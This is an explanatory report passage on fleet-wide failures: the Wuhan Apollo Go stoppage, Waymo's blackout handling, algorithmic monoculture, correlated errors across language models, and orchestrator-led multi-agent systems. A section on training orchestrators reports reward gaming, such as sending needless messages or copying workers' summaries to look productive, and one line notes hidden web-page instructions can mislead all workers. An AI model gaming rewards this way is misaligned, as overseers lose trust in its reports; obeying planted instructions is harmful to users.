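The failure in Wuhan was more sudden. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cited a traffic police officer who said that at least 100 cars had stopped.

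The whole fleet may not have stopped. According to an automatically generated summary on Caixin Global's page, Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan in late 2024. If the fleet was still that size, perhaps a tenth of it was stranded, but it is unclear how many cars were on the road that evening.

The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out into heavy traffic and called the police. Local media reported that some were stuck for nearly two hours. Police said nobody was injured.

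Some passengers reached an agent much more easily than others. One, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), said the car stuttered as it set off, turned a corner and stopped. The screen showed that staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, the passenger pressed the emergency button, and an agent answered within seconds and blamed a network fault. Another passenger said that the system hung up each time they pressed the button, and that they had to call customer service more than 20 times to get an answer, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). As in San Francisco, the staff responsible for resolving the problem seem to have been overwhelmed.

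Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", a preliminary and vague finding. A later article, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, the central computers they communicate with, and that this triggered a safety rule that made them stop where they were. The article also mentions several rear-end collisions by drivers who could not stop in time.

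A lost connection would explain why so many cars stopped together, and it fits what the agent told the passenger. But the article gives no source for this explanation, and the agent may have been guessing. A bad software update or a mistaken command to stop could have looked the same from the street.

A city transport official said on 2 April that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. By late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). FintecDaily reported in early September that Baidu had still not explained the fault or how it had fixed it. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026), a late November article about the future of the Wuhan service, mentions the stoppage without giving a cause. The report of a lost connection therefore remains unconfirmed.

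### The permit freeze

Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service the next day. Chinese regulators then stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars nationwide, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by The Star. Without new permits, companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new tests or expand to new cities. Three government agencies also told cities with robotaxis to review their safety and improve monitoring.

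The freeze also affected Baidu's rivals, although their cars had not stopped and their existing services kept running. Regulators had not yet published the cause, and may not have known it, so other fleets might have had the same weakness.

The review finished in late June, and authorities gradually began issuing permits again. One of the first went to Momenta, for tests in Shenzhen. The new permits at first covered only testing, and each city had to carry out its own safety assessment (Tessier, *Robotaxis en Chine*, 2026). By October the carmaker Xpeng had a licence to carry paying passengers in its robotaxis in Guangzhou, according to *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (China Economic Review, 2026).

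Residents of Wuhan saw Apollo Go cars on the streets again in early July, some with safety drivers. In August people could order rides in three districts away from the busiest parts of the city, but FintecDaily reported that users in one district waited a long time without getting a car. In November local officials said that Apollo Go was carrying out road tests in one of those three districts to prepare for a phased return of its commercial service, according to 虎嗅网.

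### What should a car do without help?

Stopping is often the safest choice for a single car with a fault, but it is much less safe when 100 cars do it on busy roads. The software in each car may be unable to detect that the others have stopped too.

A *minimal risk condition* is the engineering term for the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition needs a minimum standard. He thinks a car that keeps moving safely while it waits for help, or reaches a minimal risk condition, should count as "level 4", meaning it can manage without a person taking over. If it just pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, he would arguably put it at level 3, where the system still relies on a person as backup.

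China's draft mandatory standard, completed on 16 June 2026, requires a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 凤凰网. This would cover a backlog like San Francisco's as well as a lost connection.

Regulators would have to decide what counts as a reasonable response when a car loses its connection. Stopping in the lane might be acceptable on an empty side street but not on a ring road. Regulators could test a car's response by cutting its connection on a closed track with other traffic, even without knowing what went wrong in Wuhan.

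A rule that works for one car could cause trouble when a whole fleet follows it. If 100 robotaxis on a ring road lose their connection and all pull onto the hard shoulder, the traffic lanes stay open, but ambulances may not be able to use the shoulder. That would still be much better than 100 cars stopped in the lanes.

Cars also need to be able to operate without remote help because a single event can both make them request it and cut them off from it. In San Francisco, the cars' requests still reached Waymo, but the answers took too long. Smith pointed out that if the power cut had also knocked out wireless communications, the cars could not have received any remote assistance. A major earthquake could easily knock out both power and wireless communications.

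### One instruction for the whole fleet

Waymo instead added a way to mark a region as having a blackout, which alerts cars there to expect dark traffic lights and reduces their requests for remote assistance. At the March hearing, a Waymo manager said that cars in a region-wide outage no longer need to contact remote assistance when they reach a dark light (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

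Marking a region is probably more effective than hiring more assistants, because it takes one decision however many cars are there. A company would need a very large staff to answer a surge that happens once every few years, and most of them would have little to do the rest of the time.

The drawback is that people check fewer crossings. Suppose assistants prevent a mistake at one dark junction in 1,000. Removing the check would then lead to about seven more mistakes on a day with 7,000 crossings. Some might be harmless hesitations and others collisions. If assistants almost never catch anything, the check mostly adds delay and Waymo is right to drop it.

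The blackout mark is also a shared input, so a mistake in it can affect every car in the region. If staff add the mark too late or mark too small an area, the backlog could return. If they forget to remove it when the power comes back, cars might plan for dark lights at junctions where the lights are working. The danger would depend on whether a car's software gives its cameras priority over the mark.

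Waymo has also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about broken traffic lights. In December, Waymo suspended service 55 minutes after the surge began, so an alert could save time. An alert based on the number of dark lights might have come hours earlier, because Waymo's cars were already detecting them at noon. But it would also go off during small outages that the fleet can handle.

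The next big disruption in San Francisco came on 4 July 2026. Dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Uber, which competes with Waymo for riders, blamed Waymo for several of the blockages. Barmann (2026) points out in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that more people had come than expected, many in their own cars. The robotaxis stopped partly because of the jam, though each one that ran out of power made it worse. A blackout mark would not have helped, because the disruption had little to do with traffic lights.

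### California's rules

Since July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, has let emergency officials send a robotaxi company a *geofence*, an area marked on a map. The company must tell its cars to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. Companies must also provide a telephone line for emergency services.

A geofence can keep more cars from entering an area, but it can't move one already stuck there. The Waymo on Grant Avenue was blocking a fire crew even after the city had sent two messages to avoid the area. In such cases, the city needs someone to answer the phone and move the car.

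San Francisco wants the state to go further. SFMTA asked the CPUC to work with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to make robotaxi companies write emergency plans, consult local agencies about them and test them in joint exercises. Larger fleets would face stricter requirements. The city also wants companies to disclose the number, duration and location of their stops so it can check whether a plan worked. After 4 July, the mayor asked California's transportation secretary for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

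On 14 August 2026, the CPUC allowed Waymo to expand its paid service to more of Northern and Southern California, while the commission's rulemaking on robotaxis was still open. San Diego's public transport agency had objected, citing the December blackout and warning that stopped cars could block its buses and trolleys. In May, CPUC staff had asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and Waymo had described its response teams and how it would communicate with riders. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) accepted Waymo's answer and rejected the agency's objection, explaining that staff could decide only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements.

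The CPUC leaves it to the DMV to decide whether robotaxis can operate safely on public roads. The DMV had approved the same expansion on 21 November 2025, a month before the blackout, so it could not have considered the stoppages.

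## How alike are the decisions and errors of AI models?

AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and copies of a single model are even more alike. Agents can therefore fail together even when they don't share a server, a map or a wrong instruction. Similarity helps when agents need to make the same choice, but it causes trouble when the models are all wrong or when each agent needs to do something different.

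*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field contains the same crop.

### How a better algorithm can make everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms hire one person each, choosing in random order and taking the highest-ranked applicant still available. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a more accurate program that its competitor can also use.

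Suppose there are three applicants. Ana is outstanding and the other two are ordinary. Each firm's own reviewers rank Ana first 80% of the time and last 20% of the time, and the two firms' reviewers make their mistakes independently. The program ranks her last only 10% of the time. Each firm's chance of hiring Ana is then:

| | Firm B uses its own reviewers | Firm B uses the program |
|---|---|---|
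| Firm A uses its own reviewers | A 48%, B 48% | A 44%, B 54% |
| Firm A uses the program | A 54%, B 44% | A 45%, B 45% |

Each firm has a better chance of hiring Ana if it uses the program, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, each has a 45% chance instead of the 48% it would have if both used separate reviewers. The program overlooks Ana 10% of the time, and then neither firm hires her, while separate reviewers both overlook her only 4% of the time.

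Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every journey longer. Their proof requires two conditions. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second choice. The firm that hires second must also do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then however good the firms' own reviewers are, there is some better program that both firms would adopt even though it would leave them jointly worse off.

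The losses in these examples are small. With three firms and four applicants worth between 0 and 1, each firm gets an average value of about 0.551 with the program and 0.552 without it. In another example the loss is about 4%, and in one standard model of ranking, sharing a program makes no difference. Both firms would gain from sharing a much better program, such as one that overlooked Ana only 3% of the time.

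Later work on hiring has mostly been reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the losses in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that a single shared program can outperform separate ones if it combines their information. In their simulation of firms choosing among 1,000 applicants, hiring was best when every firm used the average of all the firms' estimates, slightly worse when each firm used its own, and worse still when they all used one ordinary estimate.

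A coordinator could do something similar by consulting several models before it gives an order. The benefit depends on how often those models make different mistakes.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

Two accurate models will often agree because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks at questions that both models got wrong. In one set of test results, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a second set, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

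More accurate models agreed more often. In the first set, two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on about 60% of their shared errors, or about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Some similarities were hard to explain. A model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on roughly 3,100 questions and gave the same wrong answer on all but about four, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

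They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview at any firm. If the firms had ranked applicants randomly and independently, only about 0.3% would have got no interview. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job, so this figure does not measure how many applicants the models wrongly rejected.

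Models' errors are also correlated when they estimate numbers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models. By the formula for correlated agents given earlier, 30 estimates with that correlation are equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones. Errors in repeated estimates from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 of those are equivalent to about 1.1.

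### Similar models or hard questions?

Two students who have never met may both miss the hardest exam question, and may even choose the same tempting wrong answer. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed both of Kim's sets of test results with a statistical model that allows for such differences in question difficulty. Much of the unexplained agreement between AI models disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected.

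This does not settle the matter, because Jo and colleagues had to infer each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the affected questions will be counted as hard and the analysis will show nothing unusual. They showed this by analysing OpenAI's models alone, which then seemed hardly more alike than expected by chance. As they added other companies' models, the similarity among OpenAI's showed. They could not tell which explanation was right for the full set of test results.

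When all the agents in a fleet make the same mistake, the immediate problem is the same whatever the cause, but the cause affects what the owner can do about it. Adding a different model may help if the agents share a blind spot, but probably won't if the question is hard for every model.

### Forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. All three overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.77 on average. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to a single forecaster with some noise.

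The 0.77 figure probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro measured error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. By this measure, two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would be wrong by the same amount on every question. The comparison with people is fair only if the human figures come from similar questions and the same measure.

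Spiro also looked for signs that AI errors were spreading to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the human forecasters' combined prediction moved towards both the models' predictions and the correct answer. Once Spiro allowed for the movement towards the correct answer, the models had no detectable influence. However, the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

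In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) studied which models' forecasts are worth combining. Many leading models made highly correlated predictions, so adding a similar forecast helped little. The best combinations used accurate models that differed from each other. Grok 4 contributed more than its share because its predictions were less like those of the other leading models.

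### Are models from one company more alike?

Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company, after allowing for accuracy. The difference was 6.6 percentage points in the larger set of test results and 2.2 in the smaller one. Ross and colleagues, who compared how models trade, found no significant effect of coming from the same company.

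These results may not conflict. Kim's larger set contains more than 60,000 pairs of models, while Ross and colleagues had 21 pairs, from seven models. They list eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven include only three same-company pairs. An effect of a few percentage points would be very hard to detect in so few pairs. Kim's résumé ratings, from 20 models, also showed no significant company effect.

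Other experiments from 2026 suggest that sharing a company or model family is an unreliable sign that two models will behave alike. The study of numerical estimates found that models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), adding an auditor from another family to make a fact-checking system more independent did not reduce the shared errors. A Gemma model and a large Qwen model, from different companies, made more similar mistakes than two Qwen models of different sizes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested AI models as judges of other models' answers, the effect of belonging to the same family differed between the two datasets.

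Two models trained from the same starting point seem to make more similar errors than other pairs of models do. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared two judges trained from one Qwen model in the same way except for the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices). Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models was 0.24.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain that retraining on the same data can avoid a mistake caused by an unlucky random choice, but not one caused by a gap in the data. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 has an unusual but excellent qualification. A sample of 1,000 past applicants has about a 37% chance of containing nobody like this. If it contains none, every program trained on it may reject such people. With 2,000 past applicants, the chance of containing none falls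 to about 14%.

A company that uses models from three developers therefore can't assume that their errors are independent. Comparing the models' past mistakes is probably more informative than comparing their developers. The fact-checking study replaced a single AI judge with each of six systems in which a second model reviewed the first stage's work. The system whose mistakes least resembled the judge's gained 10 points and the one whose mistakes were most similar gained 3, though six systems are too few to establish a rule.

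### Choosing the same thing or something different

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people and 16 AI models to name a city, a colour, a letter of the alphabet and nine other things, none of which had a wrong answer. One group only had to give a valid answer. The researchers promised a second group a reward for giving the same answer as another participant of the same type (human or AI), and a third group a reward for giving a different one. Each model answered every question 50 times under each set of instructions, with no memory of its earlier answers. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

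| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Give the same answer | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Give different answers | 3.5% | 27% | 9% |

The models were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing, though they did respond to the instructions. When they could name any positive number, they chose 1 about 6% of the time, but this rose to 79% when they had to match. When they had to differ, their written reasoning often mentioned choosing something obscure, which is sensible but fails if both copies pick the same obscure answer.

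If ten copies of a typical model each had to choose something different without communicating, about 12 of the 45 possible pairs would make the same choice. Among ten people, one or two pairs would. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 made the same choice 11% of the time, and copies of Gemma 3 did so 93% of the time. Models that reason step by step made the same choice less often on average.

Mixing models reduced clashes from 27% to 9%, but it also reduced successful matching from 72% to 53%. Ballestero and colleagues then changed the models' *temperature*, a setting that controls how random their answers are. The lowest setting made copies agree more on every task. They agreed less at the highest setting, but the differences were not statistically significant. People were still better at choosing differently from one another.

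The models varied their answers much more when they were asked to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random than when the instructions only rewarded them for differing. With the list method, two copies of the same model gave the same answer 12% of the time, and two different models did so 4% of the time. Giving each copy the profile of a different person, with an age, occupation and education, made the models behave more like people, but they still clashed more often than people did. Telling the models that they were playing against an identical copy had little effect on average, although it helped those that do not reason step by step.

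*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports the same asymmetry in about 53,000 games. Copies of a model did well when both gained from choosing the same action, but often chose the same role when they should have taken different ones. The earlier experiment with AI drivers fits this pattern, because a warning left nearly all of them on one road. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) similarly found that AI agents competing for limited capacity coordinated no better than people or simple programs.

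An orchestrator can avoid many of these clashes by assigning each worker a different task, but that does not help if the workers all misread their tasks in the same way.

### AI traders

Ross and colleagues tested decisions where the right action depends on evidence, giving seven models 64 trading situations that varied in the gap between an asset's price and its estimated value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each model's trading that the gap explained and compared the rest. Models that scored higher on general tests of capability were more alike in this remaining behaviour. Averaging over any number of these more capable models could reduce the variance of the remaining behaviour only to about half that of a single model.

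Some of the remaining behaviour is reasonable, because a sensible trader may also respond to price movements or analysts' opinions. The more capable models may therefore behave alike partly because they use this information well.

In the simulated markets described earlier, the asset's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 a third of the way through and fell to $90 in the last third. When every trader was a copy of the same AI model and received roughly accurate estimates of this value, the price was off by an average of $1.33 to $2.10 once the market had settled. The error was lowest with the model that traded most aggressively when the price looked wrong.

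False commentary that the estimate was too high reversed this benefit, making the error five to seven times as large as with random traders. With ordinary, mixed commentary, every order the models placed moved the price towards the true value. With the false commentary, 42% to 68% did, depending on the model. Random orders would do so about half the time.

This experiment is a weak guide to real markets. Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three to five times, with one asset and mostly small, cheap models. The false commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the result partly measures how readily models follow instructions. The experiment is therefore more relevant to a coordinator that gives agents a wrong instruction than to a market where traders read misleading news.

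It also can't show that the similarity between models caused the harm. Each simulated market contained copies of only one AI model, and models from both Anthropic and Google did badly when tested separately. A mixture would probably have made much the same mistake, because all the agents would still have received the same false commentary.

### Where models differ, or similarity does not matter

Models that give similar answers may still react differently to wording. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how strongly they affected each model. The rankings were almost unrelated across model families, with correlations such as 0.12 and −0.04. The only clear correlation, 0.44, was between two OpenAI models. An unfortunate phrase in an instruction might therefore mislead one model, and probably every copy of it, but not a different model. Ballestero and colleagues cite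 a bargaining study by Imas and colleagues that found no evidence that outcomes became more uniform when AI handled the negotiations.

Accuracy can also matter more than variety. In Kim's hiring simulations, firms hired the best applicants when each used one of the latest models, even though these models were more alike than randomly chosen ones. Applicants who found a job were most likely to get one they preferred when every firm used the same model, because the strongest applicants could choose among several offers.

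Even copies of one model can contribute more if they work from different information. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which discussion improved forecasts in groups of different models but not in groups of copies. It also describes a study in which giving each agent its own part of the evidence prevented herding and led to more substantial revisions than giving all agents the same documents.

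## What goes wrong when one AI model directs many others?

One mistake by an orchestrator can mislead all its worker agents, whereas a worker's mistake usually spoils only its own part of the task, and the orchestrator may catch it. It is unclear whose mistakes cause more failures. In one 2026 study, researchers blamed the orchestrator for about two thirds of failures, and in another for 18–29%.

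Central direction can still be worth the risk. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared teams of AI agents with single agents. Teams of workers directed by an orchestrator had an 81% higher success rate than a single agent on financial research, but only half its success rate on a planning task.

### One task, step by step

In the earlier example of comparing fifty airlines' safety records, the orchestrator first splits the task, which includes deciding what each worker should find out. If it requests the number of accidents since 2015 but not the number of flights, all fifty workers may return accurate figures, and the final table will still make large airlines look dangerous. Checking the figures against their sources would not reveal the problem. If one worker misreads a report and counts 12 accidents instead of 2, only one row is wrong, and it may stand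 out from the others.

Next, the orchestrator assigns the parts to workers. A bad rule for choosing them could send all fifty airlines to agents that can't search the web and have to answer from memory. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple program that used keywords and labels to decide how to handle a task. It was right in all 16 cases where the labels matched the task and wrong in all ten where they were misleading or missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the task descriptions, was right in all 26. The researchers had chosen the ten cases to defeat keyword matching, so the program would probably do better on ordinary tasks.

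Software faults can also disrupt this step. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) describes a report from a developer using CrewAI, a tool for building teams of agents. The manager agent was sending structured data where the software expected plain text. A mismatch like this could block every job the manager tries to hand over.

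The orchestrator also gives workers background information. If it tells them all to use a database that stops in 2022, every row will miss recent accidents. Harmful text that the orchestrator reads, such as instructions hidden in a web page, can also affect all its workers.

A single piece of background information can influence many agents. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes an investment system in which 44 agents recommend how to divide an institution's money among 18 types of asset. One agent first judges the state of the economy, and all the agents that study individual types of asset use its judgment. In a run from March 2026, it concluded that a period of growth was nearing its end and that inflation might rise. The agent for US growth shares then forecast a return of 6.2%, below the 8.2% that a standard blend of methods gave, mainly because the shares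 were expensive.

Later, 21 agents propose portfolios, review each other's work and vote. The forecasts they use have already been shaped by the first agent's view of the economy, so their votes are not independent checks on that view. If the first agent is wrong, most of the others could be wrong in the same direction.

When the workers finish, the orchestrator combines their results and can spoil fifty correct answers by misreading one column heading. It can also override the workers' rankings. In the investment run, the final agent gave the largest weight, 11.1%, to a method that the 21 agents had ranked 19th, and 3.1% to the one they had ranked first. Ang and colleagues defend this weighting because the final agent favoured portfolios close to the average of all the proposals. But a badly chosen rule at this stage could just as easily discard good work.

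An orchestrator can catch a worker's mistake by checking its results, perhaps by giving an airline with a suspicious result to a second worker. It is much less likely to catch its own mistakes. If it wrongly interprets the request as asking for accident totals, it will check that it has fifty totals, but probably not whether the user wanted totals.

Finally, the orchestrator has to decide when to stop, because stopping too early may leave some rows empty and stopping too late means fifty workers keep spending money on a finished task. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that orchestrators detected a worker's error and changed the plan, but then lost track of the task and either repeated the same steps or stopped too soon.

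### How far does one error spread?

Chen, Gu and colleagues introduced a fault early in a chain of sums, where each stage used the previous stage's answer, and counted how many later answers it made wrong. In a chain of three stages, a fault that the model could not easily fix made an average of 0.93 later answers wrong, out of a possible one. In a chain of seven, the average was 4.67 out of a possible five.

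These numbers are high partly because of the experiment's design. A wrong number fed into a sum almost always produces another wrong number, whereas a worker reading a report might notice that something doesn't fit. The experiment also used one Claude model for every stage, so it did not involve separate agents.

The final answer was right far more often with some types of fault than with others, as the table shows. The researchers tested each type 30 times on the sums and 30 times on the same calculation presented as a loan application.

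| Fault | Sums | Loan application |
|---|---|---|
| A tool stops working | 100% | 70% |
| An instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The background information is wrong | 0% | 0% |
| Two agents' results conflict | 0% | 0% |
| An agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

When a tool failed, Claude could see the failure and do the sum by hand. The last three faults gave no such warning, and trying again did not help because they were still there.

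In a separate test, Claude recovered from 67% of the harder faults when it was given the correct value from the previous stage and permission to fix anything that looked wrong. With the same permission but without the correct value, it recovered from 8%. It rarely found the error without something reliable to compare with.

In a chain, a mistake passes from one agent to the next, while an orchestrator can send it to fifty workers at once. This also gives fifty agents a chance to object. If each worker had an independent 10% chance of questioning a bad instruction, the chance that at least one would question it would be 99.5%, but copies of one model are unlikely to be that independent. An objection also helps only if the orchestrator takes it seriously when the other 49 workers have reported no problem.

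Even if the orchestrator's plan is sound, its workers can all fail for the same reason, such as an outage at the company whose model they use. An update that changed how the model interprets instructions could affect every worker on the same day, including those of other orchestrators that use the model.

### How often is the orchestrator to blame?

Zhu and colleagues built four systems, for online research, programming, web browsing and answering questions from stored information. In each, an orchestrator running on GPT-4o directed workers running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. People sorted the failures by hand, blaming the orchestrator for errors in planning or choosing workers, and the workers for errors in using tools. On average, the orchestrator was responsible for 67.7% of failures, ranging from about 64% in web browsing to 79% in question answering.

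In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 220 failures in three other systems and attributed 18–29% of them to orchestrators or planners. They attributed about half or more to components that did practical work, such as searching the web or editing code.

The choice of systems explains some of the gap. One of the three, SWE-Agent, is a single agent whose planning and tool use the researchers treated as separate components. Another assembles a new team for each task. But the third, Magentic-One, has an orchestrator directing a fixed set of specialists, and Zhu and colleagues based their programming system on it. The two studies also shared some test questions.

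The labels differ more. Chen, Wang and colleagues looked for the point at which failure became inevitable, so if a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they blamed that agent. Suppose an orchestrator sends a worker to an unreliable website, the worker copies a wrong figure, and a checking agent approves it. Zhu and colleagues could count this as bad planning, while Chen, Wang and colleagues would blame the checking agent. Their rule can still blame the orchestrator, because in many systems the orchestrator does the checking.

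Zhu and colleagues also explain why their figure may overstate the orchestrator's role. Orchestrators often dealt with workers' errors by changing the plan, which gave them more to keep track of. If an orchestrator recovered from three failed searches and then lost track of its progress, the figure would count the failure as the orchestrator's, even though the failed searches had led to it.

Newer models may plan better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but they still had difficulty when Zhu and colleagues tested them on 679 generated tasks with seven workers. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 44% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 29% and GPT-5 completed 12%. GPT-5 seemed to do worse with more reasoning, getting 25% of steps right at a high reasoning setting and 30% at a low one. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning leaves the model less attention for its instructions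 and the workers' reports. But all the models received the same prompts, and GPT-5 might have done better with prompts written for it.

Neither percentage is very precise, because it is often hard to tell which component caused a failure. In the study of 220 failures, annotators agreed fairly well on the component to blame (0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) but less well on the exact step (0.64).

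AI models have more trouble tracing a failure to its source. Given full records of what each component had read and written, an AI agent identified the responsible component 66% of the time but the right step only 30%. In Magentic-One, it found 52% of the decisive mistakes that came late in a task and 8% of the early ones. Magentic-One's failures mostly began early, during planning, so a company that relied on an AI model to investigate them would miss many of the orchestrator's mistakes.

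Developers' reports also suggest that orchestration causes many problems. Rehman and colleagues classified 944 problems from 21 open-source projects and found that the most common type concerned orchestration and execution. This category is broad, and the reports describe software problems that developers noticed, so they don't show how often an orchestrator gives bad instructions.

A better orchestrator may not be the best remedy, even if orchestrators cause most failures. Kim and colleagues, most of them at Google, combined strong and weak models on a web research task. With each of the three companies' models, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. Strong workers may be able to make sense of poor instructions, whereas weak workers can fail even when the instructions are good.

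### Can workers correct each other?

Worker models can discuss their answers to try to catch mistakes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 discussions in which groups of AI models reached a wrong answer after more than one round. In 94.9% of them, the group failed to correct an error. A high percentage is expected here, because a group that reaches a wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to correct an error.

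Reasoning errors were as common in the 500 successful discussions as in the failed ones, at 35%. But the group stuck with a wrong interpretation of the question in 60% of the failed discussions and only 8% of the successful ones.

Discussion mostly preserved the initial majority's answer. When that answer was right, the majority stayed right about 91% of the time, but when it was wrong, the group reached the right answer only about a third of the time. An orchestrator that settles disagreements by counting votes would therefore often keep the wrong answer, even if one worker had found the right one.

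Adding a hierarchy to the debates made groups change their minds less often, but neither the hierarchy nor increasing the group from three agents to seven significantly reduced failures. Access to relevant documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. The debates mostly used fairly small models, and every agent answered the same question. Workers with separate jobs have less opportunity to contradict each other, so they may correct even fewer mistakes.

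### Bad habits from training

Developers can train an orchestrator by rewarding it when the team does well, but it may learn to earn the reward in unhelpful ways. Zhang's survey of this research lists several.

The orchestrator may stop delegating and do everything itself. This is hard to correct because training doesn't show how the task would have gone if the orchestrator had made the opposite choice. Moonshot therefore gave its Kimi orchestrator extra rewards for running workers in parallel and for getting useful results from them, then gradually removed these rewards. According to Zhang, removing them too abruptly can bring the problem back.

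An orchestrator can also learn to send nearly all the work to one worker. Suppose one of ten workers succeeds 52% of the time and the others 50%. An orchestrator rewarded only for success has a reason to choose the 52% worker every time. Ten one-hour jobs would then take ten hours instead of one, and any weakness specific to that worker would affect all ten jobs.

Other habits make a team look more productive than it is. If a reward depends on individual messages, the orchestrator may send more of them than it needs. It may also copy workers' summaries into its own record, which looks like progress but adds no information. Habits learned with a small team may also not suit a large one, a problem Zhang considers under-studied.

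### Central direction or independent agents?

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. They gave every arrangement the same tools and roughly the same total computing budget. The table shows average success rates for a single agent, several agents working separately, and several agents directed by an orchestrator.

| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator and workers |
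|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |

Averaged over the six tasks, the success rate was just over 45% for a single agent, 44% for agents with an orchestrator and 38% for independent agents. Agents with an orchestrator did better than independent agents on every task except the last, but they clearly beat a single agent only on financial research.

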